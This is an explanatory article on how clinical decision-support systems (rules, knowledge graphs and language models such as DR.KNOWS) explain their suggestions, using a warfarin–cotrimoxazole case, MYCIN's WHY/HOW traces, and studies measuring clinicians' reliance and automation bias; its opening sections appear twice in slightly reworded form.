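# Explanations and Sources in Clinical Decision Support: Showing Clinicians Why a Suggestion Was Made

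## Clinical recommenders, explanations and how reliance is measured

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information or suggestions about the care of a particular patient. Some of it only displays facts, such as the normal range beside a blood result. A clinical recommender selects or ranks options, such as which drug to give, which test to order or which diagnosis to consider first. The clinician still makes the decision and is responsible for it. Recommenders make mistakes, and clinicians also reject a good deal of correct advice, so designers often show the reasons for a suggestion, hoping that clinicians will accept correct advice more readily and notice when advice is wrong. To test whether this works, researchers need to know when the advice was right, and to measure what clinicians do with it separately from what they think of the software.

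### A patient on warfarin

For example, a woman who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, for an irregular heartbeat might have a urinary infection. Her doctor starts to order the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, but the recommender advises against it and proposes a different antibiotic.

The advice has good grounds. Warfarin blocks an enzyme that activates vitamin K, which the body needs to make several clotting factors. Vega, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Warfarin and Antibiotics*, explain that the margin between too little warfarin and too much is narrow. Clinicians therefore regularly check the patient's INR, a blood measure that rises as clotting slows. The antibiotic can raise the INR because it disrupts the gut bacteria that produce vitamin K and because its sulfamethoxazole component inhibits CYP2C9, a liver enzyme that breaks down warfarin. Estimating how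 much harm follows requires patient data. Fischer and colleagues (2010), in *Hemorrhage during warfarin therapy associated with cotrimoxazole* (another name for the same antibiotic), followed 134,637 older people on warfarin in Ontario, 2,151 of whom went to hospital with bleeding in the upper gut. The odds of having recently received the antibiotic were 3.84 times as high among those patients as among matched controls. The researchers found no significant association for amoxicillin or ampicillin.

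### Three kinds of recommender

The oldest approach is the hand-written rule. For example, an expert writes a rule that advises against a new order for trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole if the patient takes warfarin, and the software checks both conditions against the patient's record. Real rules can be more detailed. In *Warfarin + Sulfamethoxazole-trimethoprim*, Malone, Horn and colleagues drew up a decision table for this pair of drugs with three questions: is there a suitable alternative antibiotic, could the warfarin dose be reduced in advance, and is the patient over 65? They recommend using an alternative antibiotic if a suitable one exists, and otherwise suggest cutting the warfarin dose by 10–25% and checking the INR more often.

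A knowledge graph holds medical facts as a network of concepts joined by typed relations. Each fact is a triple, e.g. (sulfamethoxazole, inhibits, CYP2C9) or (CYP2C9, breaks down, warfarin). A program can find the interaction between sulfamethoxazole and warfarin by following the chain from one drug to the other, so nobody has to write a rule for that pair. PrimeKG, one of the graphs surveyed in *Semantic Reasoning in Medicine* (Sherafatmandjoo, Akbari and Rahmati, 2026), joins more than 129,000 concepts with 4 million relations from 20 sources. A graph that large will also contain many chains that are true but clinically unimportant.

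Other systems learn from data. A model trained on past patients' records might estimate this woman's risk of bleeding without anyone having written a rule. A language model may retrieve documents, such as a guideline and a drug label, and compose its advice from their text. These kinds of system can overlap. In DR.KNOWS, another system in the survey by Sherafatmandjoo and colleagues, a program retrieves paths from a medical knowledge graph and adds them to a language model's input to guide its diagnosis.

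Software that follows rules or a graph path can print the steps that produced a suggestion, because those steps are already in words or symbols. For a learned model, someone has to compute an explanation afterwards or ask the model for one, and neither method guarantees an accurate account of what drove the output.

### What the screen can show

For the woman on warfarin, a screen could display four things besides the advice. The first is the inference path: sulfamethoxazole inhibits CYP2C9, which breaks down warfarin, so warfarin builds up and bleeding becomes more likely. The second is the sources, perhaps the Ontario study and a drug label. The third is a confidence value, say 90%, which gives the system's degree of certainty. The fourth is a severity label, such as "major", which grades the harm that may follow if the doctor carries on. Confidence and severity are easy to confuse, but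 a system can assign high confidence to a trivial interaction and low confidence to a deadly one.

The four also don't always agree. DrugCentral, an online drug database, includes label text that supports the path, listing sulfamethoxazole as an inhibitor of CYP2C9 and warfarin as a drug that the enzyme processes. The decision table advises avoiding the two drugs together, but a doctor who clicks through to the US label for the injected form, the FDA's *BACTRIM (sulfamethoxazole and trimethoprim) injection, for intravenous use*, will find milder advice. The label forbids combining the antibiotic with the heart drug dofetilide, but for warfarin it only recommends monitoring clotting.

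Explanation also differs from provenance. An explanation is the reason the system made a suggestion, while provenance is the record of where each piece of information came from, who entered it and which version the system used. Suppose a cardiologist moved the woman from warfarin to another anticoagulant last spring and nobody updated her medication list. The explanation that the antibiotic can cause bleeding in patients on warfarin is still sound pharmacology, but the warning is wrong because she no longer takes warfarin. The doctor could detect the error only from the date and author of the warfarin entry. Conversely, a doctor can't tell from excellent references listed under a suggestion whether the system used them.

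### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, the belief that a system will help when one is uncertain and has something to lose, while reliance is behaviour, what the clinician does with the advice. Either can occur without the other. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still decides that following the advice is the best option available. Similarly, a doctor may think little of a recommender and still switch antibiotics as it suggests, because she loses nothing by switching.

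Researchers mostly measure trust as an attitude, by asking people about it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies. Of the 57 that measured trust, 41 used self-reports such as questionnaires. These may reveal little about behaviour. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), 223 dermatologists each classified 24 pictures of skin lesions, first alone and then with advice from an image-reading AI. (The AI was not rule-based, but the same measures apply to any adviser.) Trust scores accounted for 5.8% of the variation in how far the dermatologists moved towards the advice. Those who trusted the system more were better at taking up correct advice but worse at resisting incorrect advice, so a higher trust score is not necessarily better.

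### Measuring reliance

When the decision is a number, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the woman cannot take any other antibiotic, so the doctor has to lower her warfarin dose instead. The doctor first plans a 5% cut, the system advises 25%, and she settles on 10%. The weight of advice is (10 − 5) / (25 − 5) = 0.25, so she moved a quarter of the way from her plan to the advice. A value of 0 means she ignored the advice, 1 means she adopted it, and a negative value means she moved away from it. If her first plan already equals the advice, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. The weight of advice does not measure whether a 25% cut was a good idea.

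For decisions where each answer is either right or wrong, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two rates that take correctness into account. Both require the person to commit to an answer before seeing the advice.

- Reliance on correct advice: of the cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right, the share that end right.
- Self-reliance: of the cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong, the share that end right.

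The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study made 5,352 decisions. In 1,384 of them, the first answer was wrong and the advice was right, and the dermatologist's final answer was right in 139 (10%). In another 569, the first answer was right and the advice was wrong, and the dermatologist kept the right answer in 487 (86%). Both rates exclude the other 3,399 decisions, because the first answer and the advice were both right or both wrong. If a doctor already agrees with the system and keeps her answer, it is impossible to tell whether she relied on it.

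The advice seldom changed these dermatologists' minds. Their accuracy rose by about one percentage point, to 65%, although the advice was right in 19 cases out of 24. If they had accepted every suggestion, they would have scored 79%, with a self-reliance of zero. Some earlier writers on automation would call that appropriate reliance, because they apply the term to whichever pattern gives the best results. Schemmer and colleagues reserve it for a person and system who together outperform either one alone, which blind acceptance can never achieve. On their own argument, I think the main question is whether people can spot the system's errors.

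## Clinical recommenders, explanations and how reliance is measured

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information or suggestions about the care of a particular patient. Some of it only displays facts, such as a normal range beside a blood result. A clinical recommender selects or ranks options, such as drugs to give, tests to order or diagnoses to consider. The clinician still makes the decision and is responsible for it. Recommenders make mistakes, and clinicians also reject a good deal of correct advice, so designers often show the reasons for a suggestion. They hope this will help clinicians accept good advice more readily and notice bad advice. To test whether it does, researchers need to measure what clinicians do with the advice separately from what they think of the software, and to know when the advice was right.

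### A patient on warfarin

For example, a doctor is treating a urinary infection in a woman who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, for an irregular heartbeat. The doctor starts an order for the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, and the recommender suggests replacing it with a different antibiotic.

The advice is well founded. Warfarin blocks an enzyme that activates vitamin K, which the body needs to make several clotting factors. The margin between too little warfarin and too much is narrow (Vega, Smith and colleagues, 2023, *Warfarin and Antibiotics*), so clinicians regularly check the patient's INR, a blood measure that rises as clotting slows. The antibiotic can raise the INR in two ways. It disrupts the gut bacteria that produce vitamin K, and its sulfamethoxazole component inhibits CYP2C9, a liver enzyme that breaks down warfarin.

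Measuring how much harm follows requires patient data. In *Hemorrhage during warfarin therapy associated with cotrimoxazole*, Fischer and colleagues (2010) searched the records of 134,637 older people on warfarin in Ontario, 2,151 of whom went to hospital with bleeding in the upper gut. The odds of having received cotrimoxazole (another name for the same antibiotic) in the previous two weeks were 3.84 times as high among those patients as among matched controls. The researchers found no significant association for amoxicillin or ampicillin.

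### Three kinds of recommender

The oldest approach is the hand-written rule. For example, an expert writes a rule that advises against a new order for trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole if the patient takes warfarin, and the software checks both conditions against the patient's record. Real rules can be more detailed. In *Warfarin + Sulfamethoxazole-trimethoprim*, Malone, Horn and colleagues drew up a decision table for this pair of drugs, based on whether there is a suitable alternative antibiotic, whether the warfarin dose could be reduced in advance, and whether the patient is over 65. They recommend using an alternative antibiotic if there is one. Otherwise, they suggest reducing the warfarin dose by 10–25% and checking the INR more often.

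A knowledge graph holds medical facts as a network of concepts joined by typed relations. Each fact is a triple, e.g. (sulfamethoxazole, inhibits, CYP2C9) or (CYP2C9, breaks down, warfarin). A program can find the interaction between sulfamethoxazole and warfarin by following the chain from one to the other, even if nobody has written a rule about that pair. PrimeKG, one of the graphs surveyed in *Semantic Reasoning in Medicine* (Sherafatmandjoo, Akbari and Rahmati, 2026), joins more than 129,000 concepts with 4 million relations from 20 sources. A graph that size will also contain many chains that are true but clinically unimportant.

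Other systems use models that learn from data. One trained on past patients' records might estimate this woman's risk of bleeding without anyone having written a rule. A language model may retrieve documents, such as a guideline and a drug label, and compose its advice from their text. These kinds of system can overlap. For example, DR.KNOWS, another system that Sherafatmandjoo and colleagues describe, retrieves paths from a medical knowledge graph and adds them to a language model's input to guide its diagnosis.

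When a suggestion comes from a rule or a graph path, the software can print the steps that produced it, because they are already in words or symbols. Explaining a learned model's suggestion means computing an explanation afterwards or prompting the model for one, and neither method is guaranteed to show what caused the output.

### What the screen can show

For the woman on warfarin, a screen could show four things besides the advice. The first is the inference path: sulfamethoxazole inhibits CYP2C9, which breaks down warfarin, so warfarin builds up and bleeding becomes more likely. The second is the list of sources, perhaps the Ontario study and a drug label. The third is a confidence value, such as 90%, which is the system's estimate of how likely it is to be right. The fourth is a severity label, such as "major", which grades the harm that may follow if the doctor goes ahead. Confidence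 and severity are easy to confuse, but a system can assign high confidence to a trivial interaction and low confidence to a deadly one.

The four are not always consistent, either. DrugCentral, an online drug database, carries label text that supports the path, listing sulfamethoxazole as an inhibitor of CYP2C9 and warfarin as a drug that the enzyme processes. But a doctor who clicks through from the decision table's advice to "avoid" the combination will find milder instructions in the FDA's *BACTRIM (sulfamethoxazole and trimethoprim) injection, for intravenous use*, the US label for the injected form. The FDA, the US drug regulator, rules out combining the antibiotic with the heart drug dofetilide, but for warfarin it only asks clinicians to monitor clotting.

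Explanation also differs from provenance. An explanation gives the reason the system made a suggestion, while provenance is the record of where each piece of information came from, who entered it and which version the system used. Suppose a cardiologist moved the woman from warfarin to another anticoagulant last spring and nobody updated her medication list. The warning that her antibiotic could lead to bleeding would still rest on sound pharmacology, but it would be wrong because she no longer takes warfarin. Only the date and author of the warfarin entry would reveal the error. Sources can also mislead, because a doctor cannot tell from a list of excellent references under a suggestion whether the system used any of them.

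### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, the belief that the system will help when the user is uncertain and has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, what the clinician does with the advice. Either can occur without the other. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still decides that following the advice is the best option available. Similarly, the doctor in the warfarin case may distrust the recommender and still switch antibiotics because she loses nothing by switching.

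Studies usually measure trust through self-reports such as questionnaires. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, and 41 of the 57 that measured trust used self-reports. Such answers may reveal little about behaviour. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) had 223 dermatologists each classify 24 pictures of skin lesions, first alone and then with advice that supposedly came from an image-reading AI. Such an AI is not a rule-based system, but the same measures apply to any adviser. Trust scores accounted for 5.8% of the variation in how far the dermatologists moved towards the advice. Those who trusted the system more were better at accepting correct advice but worse at resisting incorrect advice, so a higher trust score does not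 by itself show that clinicians rely on a system appropriately.

### Measuring reliance

When the decision is a number, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the woman cannot take any other antibiotic, the doctor has to lower her warfarin dose instead. The doctor first plans a cut of 5%, the system advises 25%, and she settles on 10%. The weight of advice is (10 − 5) / (25 − 5) = 0.25, meaning that she moved a quarter of the way from her first plan to the advice. A value of 0 means she ignored the advice, 1 means she adopted it, and a negative value means she moved away from it. If her first plan equals the advice, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. The formula does not take into account whether a 25% cut was a good idea.

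For tasks where each answer is either right or wrong, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two rates that take correctness into account. Both require the person to commit to an answer before seeing the advice.

- Reliance on correct advice: of the cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right, the share that end right.
- Self-reliance: of the cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong, the share that end right.

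The dermatologists in the study by Küper and colleagues made 5,352 decisions. In 1,384 of them, the first answer was wrong and the advice was right, and the dermatologists switched to the right answer in 139 (10%). In another 569, the first answer was right and the advice was wrong, and the dermatologists kept their answer in 487 (86%). Both rates exclude the other 3,399 decisions, in which the first answer and the advice were both right or both wrong. If a doctor already agrees with the system and keeps her answer, nobody can tell whether she relied on it.

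These dermatologists were reluctant to change their answers, so their accuracy rose by only about one percentage point, to 65%, although the advice was right in 19 of 24 cases. If they had accepted every suggestion, they would have scored 79%, with a self-reliance of zero. Some earlier writers on automation would call that appropriate reliance, since they apply the term to whichever pattern gives the best results. Schemmer and colleagues reserve it for a person and system who together outperform either one alone, which blind acceptance can never achieve.

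Explanations can help clinicians catch a system's errors when those errors follow a pattern clinicians can learn to recognize, such as errors caused by outdated medication lists. If the errors are random, scrutiny won't separate good advice from bad, and the sensible policy is to follow whichever is more accurate on average, the clinician or the system.

Many experimenters report a simpler measure, which is how often people agree with the advice. An invented example shows the problem with it. In 70 of 100 cases, the doctors' first answer matches the advice, and it is right in 60 of those and wrong in 10. In another 20 cases the doctors start out wrong and the advice is right, and in the last 10 they start out right and the advice is wrong. Three hospitals then add an explanation to the same advice, and agreement rises from 81 cases to 86 at each of them.

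| | Right advice taken up (of 20) | Wrong advice taken up (of 10) | Agreement | Final answers right | Reliance on correct advice | Self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 8 | 3 | 81 | 75 | 40% | 70% |
| Hospital A | 14 | 2 | 86 | 82 | 70% | 80% |
| Hospital B | 12 | 4 | 86 | 78 | 60% | 60% |
| Hospital C | 8 | 8 | 86 | 70 | 40% | 20% |

Doctors at hospital A have become better at telling good advice from bad. At hospital C, all the additional advice that doctors accept is wrong, which is over-reliance. Doctors at hospital B accept more advice of both kinds, and because most of the advice is right, their accuracy improves even though they also accept more errors. So a rise in accuracy doesn't show that doctors have become better at telling good advice from bad either.

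A real experiment had a result like Hospital B's. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested explanations in ordinary language, a format that rule-based systems also use. The explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but their effect was not measurably different when the advice was right than when it was wrong. The paper cautions against reading the gain as a better ability to tell right advice from wrong.

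Few studies so far record enough to make this distinction, and clinicians seldom take part in them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour, 20 of them with lay people or crowd workers. Outside the laboratory, the clinician's answer before seeing the advice is often missing. The order itself can serve as that answer when an alert interrupts the warfarin patient's prescription, but there is no substitute when a list of likely diagnoses appears before the doctor has made up her mind.

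### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated suggestion, or to miss what the system did not flag. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 40 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, these figures do not carry over directly to practice because the system was simulated. The radiologists gave no unaided rating first, so their self-reliance cannot be calculated.

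A smaller study from July 2026 does include unaided readings, and it concerns what a system fails to flag. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers looked at the same mammograms twice, six weeks apart, the second time with a commercial AI tool. On the 14 cases where the tool missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate dropped from 71% unaided to 39%. The same thing could happen to the woman on warfarin. If another clinic prescribes the drug and it is missing from her list, no alert appears, and the doctor may take that to mean there is no problem. A system that explains only its warnings would give no explanation in this case.

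## How a rule or a knowledge graph yields a reason for a suggestion

The simplest explanation is a record of the steps the software took. An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the suggestion, which is separate from whether it is medically correct. A program can accurately report that it followed a mistaken rule, and it can also display sound pharmacology that it didn't use in its calculation.

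### A rule and its trace

Take again the woman on warfarin, whose doctor has ordered trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a urinary infection. Her hospital's software might hold this rule:

```
RULE 12
IF    the new order contains sulfamethoxazole
AND   the patient takes warfarin
AND   a suitable alternative antibiotic exists
THEN  advise replacing the order with the alternative
```

The interpreter, the part of the software that applies rules, compares each condition with the patient's record. The first two conditions match entries directly. The third needs another rule, say Rule 7, which accepts amoxicillin as an alternative if a urine culture shows that the drug works against the bacterium and the record lists no penicillin allergy. When all of Rule 7's conditions hold, the rule "fires" and its conclusion becomes a new fact, which lets Rule 12 fire too. The interpreter logs each match, and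 the log is the rule trace:

```
ADVICE   Replace trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole with amoxicillin
RULE 12 fired because
  1. the new order contains sulfamethoxazole   (order, 4 May)
  2. the patient takes warfarin                (medication list, 11 March)
  3. amoxicillin is a suitable alternative     (conclusion of Rule 7)
     RULE 7 fired because
       a. the bacterium is sensitive to amoxicillin  (culture, 3 May)
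       b. the record lists no penicillin allergy     (allergy list, 11 March)
```

This trace is faithful because the interpreter had to make these matches to reach the advice. If someone deletes the warfarin entry and reruns the software, condition 2 fails and the advice disappears. The doctor can also use the trace to check the data behind the advice. The medication list dates from March, and an empty allergy list may only mean that nobody asked the patient about allergies.

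### How MYCIN answered "why" and "how"

Much of this goes back to MYCIN, a program that a team at Stanford built in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections. Its explanations began as a debugging aid, according to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the team's history of the work. Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the current rule in LISP code, and his colleagues realised that the same display in English would tell a doctor why the program was asking a question. Randall Davis then turned the command into two, WHY and HOW.

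MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules that drew conclusions about identity, made each of their conditions a new goal, and asked the doctor when it needed a fact. It recorded every goal in a "history tree", along with the rules it had tried for that goal, whether each rule had succeeded and, if not, what had stopped it. The WHY command moved up the tree from the current question to the goal behind it, and the HOW command moved down from a conclusion to the rules or answers that had established it.

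Scott, Clancey and colleagues give a sample session in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. MYCIN has just asked whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It lists what it has already established (the organism is rod-shaped, is Gram-negative on staining and can grow with or without oxygen), then prints the rule it is trying to complete: if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria. A second WHY moves up one level, and MYCIN replies that it needs the category to identify the organism. When the doctor asks HOW it established that the organism can grow with or without oxygen, MYCIN names Rule 27. For the Gram stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question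 the doctor answered.

The program used templates to translate its rules into English. The team built every rule from a library of about 60 components, each with its own template, so no one had to write an explanation for a new rule.

MYCIN could also use the history tree to explain why it had not used a fact. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* includes a session in which a doctor asks whether the program considered steroids, which weaken the immune system. MYCIN cites a rule that would have used this fact and reports that it had already recorded the steroid condition as false. When the doctor asks how it knew, MYCIN points to the doctor's earlier answer that the patient was not a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences. From this it had concluded that the patient was not immunosuppressed and therefore had not received steroids, although nobody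 had told it anything about steroids. If the patient was in fact taking them, the doctor could find the mistake from this explanation.

### What a trace leaves out

William Clancey, a computer scientist on the project, found the limits of these explanations when he built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. One rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. A trace can show that the patient is six and that the rule fired, but it doesn't explain to a student why age matters. The drug binds to growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth. This explanation was not in MYCIN's rules, and the program could give the right advice without it.

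Rule 12 has the same gap, since it doesn't mention the enzyme CYP2C9 or bleeding. If its author had entered the wrong antibiotic, the trace would give no sign of the error.

Clancey called the missing medical reasons support knowledge. He found that MYCIN's rules also lacked strategy and structure. Strategy is the plan that determines which possibilities to pursue first, and structure is the groupings that plan relies on, such as common and unusual causes of meningitis. MYCIN tried the rules for each goal in numerical order, the order in which people had entered them. So when a student asked why one question came before another, the true answer was often that the rule behind the first question had been entered earlier.

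Clancey describes several obstacles to writing the missing steps into the rules. Physicians often cannot justify the rules they follow, or do so slowly and tentatively. Explanations also have no natural stopping point, since explaining the tetracycline rule soon leads to the theory of chemical bonds. Some causal steps are impossible to confirm in a patient. For example, doctors seldom observe how a bacterium entered the body and usually infer it from the diagnosis. Clancey concludes that causal knowledge is better suited to checking or teaching a diagnosis than to reaching one.

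His own remedy was a program that restated the conditions of MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in a general account of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site, multiplies and causes symptoms. One rule linked alcoholism to meningitis from *Diplococcus*, a bacterium that lives in the mouth and throat. For this rule, the program printed that alcoholism lets organisms from there reach the lungs and weakens the patient's defences. A student learns more from this than from the rule alone, but MYCIN did not use those steps to reach its conclusion, so the text justifies the rule without reporting the computation. A screen that shows both a justification and a record of the computation should label them separately.

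A satisfying justification can also be false. Medical students learned to associate low glucose in the spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis by picturing bacteria eating the glucose. Clancey notes that biologists have discredited this account, but it still helps people remember a correct rule. A clinician's feeling that an explanation makes sense is therefore weak evidence that it is true.

### Guidelines as rules

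Current guideline software still matches conditions against a record, but it has to define each condition in terms of coded data. A good example is HL7's *Knowledge Representation for PDDI CDS*, a trial guide to drug-interaction alerts from an organisation that sets standards for exchanging health data. It contains a rule for warfarin and NSAIDs, the group of painkillers that includes ibuprofen. The rule runs when a clinician selects or signs an order, and for most NSAIDs it has two conditions:

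- the new prescription is for a drug on a coded list of NSAIDs;
- the record contains a warfarin prescription written in the past 100 days.

If both conditions are met, the software displays a card that names the two drugs and warns of an increased risk of bleeding. It also checks for details that change the advice, such as a history of bleeding in the gut. HL7 includes further checks for corticosteroids, a type of diuretic, and high doses or several NSAIDs at once.

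The second condition is a stand-in for "the patient takes warfarin", but it can be true of a patient who has stopped taking the drug and false for one who still takes it. If the woman stopped taking warfarin last spring but it is still on her list, the 100-day limit would prevent a false warning by the autumn. It would also suppress a correct warning for a patient whose last prescription covered six months. A doctor can see the problem if the trace prints the actual test and the date of the prescription instead of "patient takes warfarin".

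Clancey's objection applies to this rule too. The statement that the combination increases the risk of bleeding is fixed text that someone typed into the rule. The software doesn't work it out, and would display it unchanged even if the pharmacology turned out to be mistaken.

The accuracy of such matching depends on the record. Isabelle, Ip and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of 3 standards-based clinical decision support (CDS) tools*, turned published recommendations into if-then statements and then into software. The first tool offered emergency patients information about blood clots, the second advised on CT scans for suspected clots in the lung, and the third advised on breast imaging for women who had already had breast cancer. The researchers entered the details of 100 real patients into a test copy of the hospital's record system and checked by hand whether each tool responded correctly.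 The tools applied their criteria with 98%, 96% and 100% accuracy, respectively, but these figures do not show whether the advice helped anyone.

The tools could not fully apply two of the criteria. The CT tool was supposed to exclude pregnant women, but it could not exclude those whose pregnancy was missing from the list of current problems. The breast tool was supposed to exclude women with stage 4 cancer, but the record did not document stage reliably, so the team left that exclusion out and accepted that some alerts would be false. A trace from the breast tool would correctly report a history of breast cancer but would not show that the guideline also includes a criterion for stage. Designers could fix this by listing the criteria the software could not check alongside those it did.

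A structured format can fail to capture much of a guideline. *A CDE-based data structure for radiotherapeutic decision-making in breast cancer* describes an attempt to express six American radiotherapy guidelines in such a format, which could represent 151 of the guidelines' 216 criteria. Only 52 of the 90 recommendations that contained criteria could be represented completely, so for the other 38 the software could at best trace part of the reasoning.

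Standards bodies have since developed ways to represent support knowledge separately. *State-of-the-Art Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)–Based Data Model and Structure Implementations* describes two projects built on FHIR, HL7's format for health data. EBMonFHIR represents the justification for a recommendation, and CPG-on-FHIR represents the instructions for carrying it out. A program can then fetch the justification for the rule that fired, but a person still has to make sure that the justification matches the rule.

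### Paths in a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph makes some of the missing medicine available to the program. The concepts are its nodes and the typed relations its edges, and a path is a chain of edges that leads from one node to another. For the woman on warfarin, the path runs through the enzyme that the two drugs share:

sulfamethoxazole → *inhibits* → CYP2C9 → *breaks down* → warfarin → *can cause* → bleeding

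A program can find this path with a general pattern. It looks for any drug X that inhibits an enzyme E, where E breaks down another drug Y, and reports that X may raise the level of Y. The path it finds for each pair of drugs is also the explanation for that report.

Edge types matter as much as nodes. Some drugs induce CYP2C9, meaning they increase its activity. If an antibiotic does this, the path still runs from the antibiotic through the enzyme to warfarin, but the warfarin level falls and the danger is a clot. A display that joins the three names with plain lines would look the same whether the antibiotic induced or inhibited the enzyme.

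Even with correct types, a path of this sort doesn't show how strongly the first drug inhibits the enzyme or how much of the second drug the enzyme metabolizes, so a trivial interaction and a dangerous one can produce the same path. The pattern is also itself a rule, and the path doesn't show the evidence behind each edge.

### Finding a path before or after the suggestion

Some systems search a knowledge graph for paths and derive the suggestion from them. Sherafatmandjoo and colleagues describe one for kidney damage caused by diabetes. Its developers extracted causal statements from medical literature and reference works and joined them to patients' records. For each visit, the program follows up to three causal edges outwards from the patient's data and collects the paths it finds as support for a diagnosis. If the suggestion depends on such a path, showing the path is faithful in the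 same sense as showing a rule trace.

Other systems rank options by score instead of looking for a path through the graph. They represent each node as a vector (a list of numbers) and adjust the numbers in training until pairs that belong together score highly. *Applying precision medicine principles to the management of multimorbidity* describes a medication recommender that works this way. It places patients, drugs and medical knowledge in one network, predicts which links between patients and drugs are missing, and recommends the drugs with the highest scores.

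A common scoring formula multiplies three vectors position by position, adds up the products and squeezes the total into a value between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = Σ (disease × relation × drug)

Suppose the disease vector is (2, 1, 0.5), the vector for the relation "treated by" is (0.5, 1, 1) and the drug vector is (1, 2, −1). The products are 1, 2 and −0.5, so their sum, s, is 2.5 and the score is about 0.92. Real vectors are much longer, but they also have no single number that represents "inhibits CYP2C9". The numbers are learned from the graph, but the calculation contains no chain of facts to show as a reason.

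A designer can still search the graph afterwards for a path between the drug and the disease, and the search will usually succeed. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a US collection of medical vocabularies, has about 4.5 million concepts and 15 million relations. Gao, Li and colleagues report in *Large Language Models and Medical Knowledge Grounding for Diagnosis Prediction* that UMLS concepts have a median of 368 direct neighbours, and one has about 33,000. If a concept has 368 neighbours and each of those has 368 more, about 135,000 two-step paths start from it. A plausible path to a high-scoring drug is therefore weak evidence of why the drug scored highly, because the same search could often find one to a low-scoring drug.

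Rajabi and Etminani (2021) write in *Towards a Knowledge Graph-Based Explainable Decision Support System in Healthcare* that knowledge graphs are "naturally built to be explainable". This is true of the graph itself, since anyone can read a triple, but not of every suggestion from a model trained on it. Calling a path an explanation of such a suggestion requires showing that the model depended on that path, for example by removing its edges, rerunning the model and checking whether the score changes.

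### DR.KNOWS: paths handed to a language model

DR.KNOWS finds its paths before there is a suggestion, but then passes them to a language model, which produces the diagnosis. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Medical Knowledge Graphs Into Large Language Models for Diagnosis Prediction*, built it to list a hospital patient's current diagnoses from the doctor's daily note. It works in six steps:

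1. A text-processing program picks out the medical concepts in the note, such as fever, cough and sepsis, and matches each to its UMLS code.
2. DR.KNOWS retrieves every concept one edge away from these. UMLS has 270 types of relation, and a physician on the team kept the 107 most useful for diagnosis, such as "causative agent of".
3. A graph neural network, a model that builds each node's vector partly from the vectors of its neighbours, turns the concepts into numbers. Concepts such as "recent", which rarely lead to a disease, receive less weight.
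4. A second learned component scores each path against the note. The design lets it separate paths that add relevant information from those that add nothing or contradict the note.
5. DR.KNOWS keeps the end points with the best scores and repeats the search from there. In one example, two steps from fever, cough and sepsis lead to "pneumonia and influenza" and "respiratory distress syndrome".
6. The selected paths go into the language model's prompt as text, with arrows between the concepts. The prompt asks for the three most likely direct and indirect diagnoses and for the reasoning behind them.

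The team trained the path selector on diagnoses from real notes, rewarding it for paths that ended at a correct one. On intensive care notes, the version with the best overall score found 37% of the reachable diagnoses, and only 19% of the concepts it proposed were correct, so the language model received many paths that ended at incorrect concepts.

The paths still helped on automatic measures. With five worked examples in the prompt, adding the paths raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's score for matching the correct diagnostic concepts from 21 to 26 out of 100. That model is now several generations old.

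Two medical professionals rated the model's output on 92 notes, once with the paths and once without. They strongly agreed that the reasoning was correct in 51 cases with paths (55%) and 46 without (50%). Gao and colleagues report this small difference as highly significant (p < 0.001), presumably because the test used the whole five-point scale. The raters judged that the reasoning omitted support for a diagnosis in 15 cases with paths and 9 without, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.16). An overall comparison, included in the preprint but not in the journal article, found no difference between the two conditions (p = 0.63). The paths may have slightly improved the stated reasoning, but there is no sign that clinicians would find the output better as a whole.

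In one case, DR.KNOWS supplied a path from "drug allergy" to an allergy to dimetindene, an antihistamine, although the note stated that the patient had no known drug allergies. It also supplied a path to cirrhosis of the liver, a correct diagnosis, but the language model left cirrhosis out of its answer. A path's presence in the prompt therefore does not show that the model used it, and a screen that listed all the retrieved paths as "reasons" would include some that the model had ignored.

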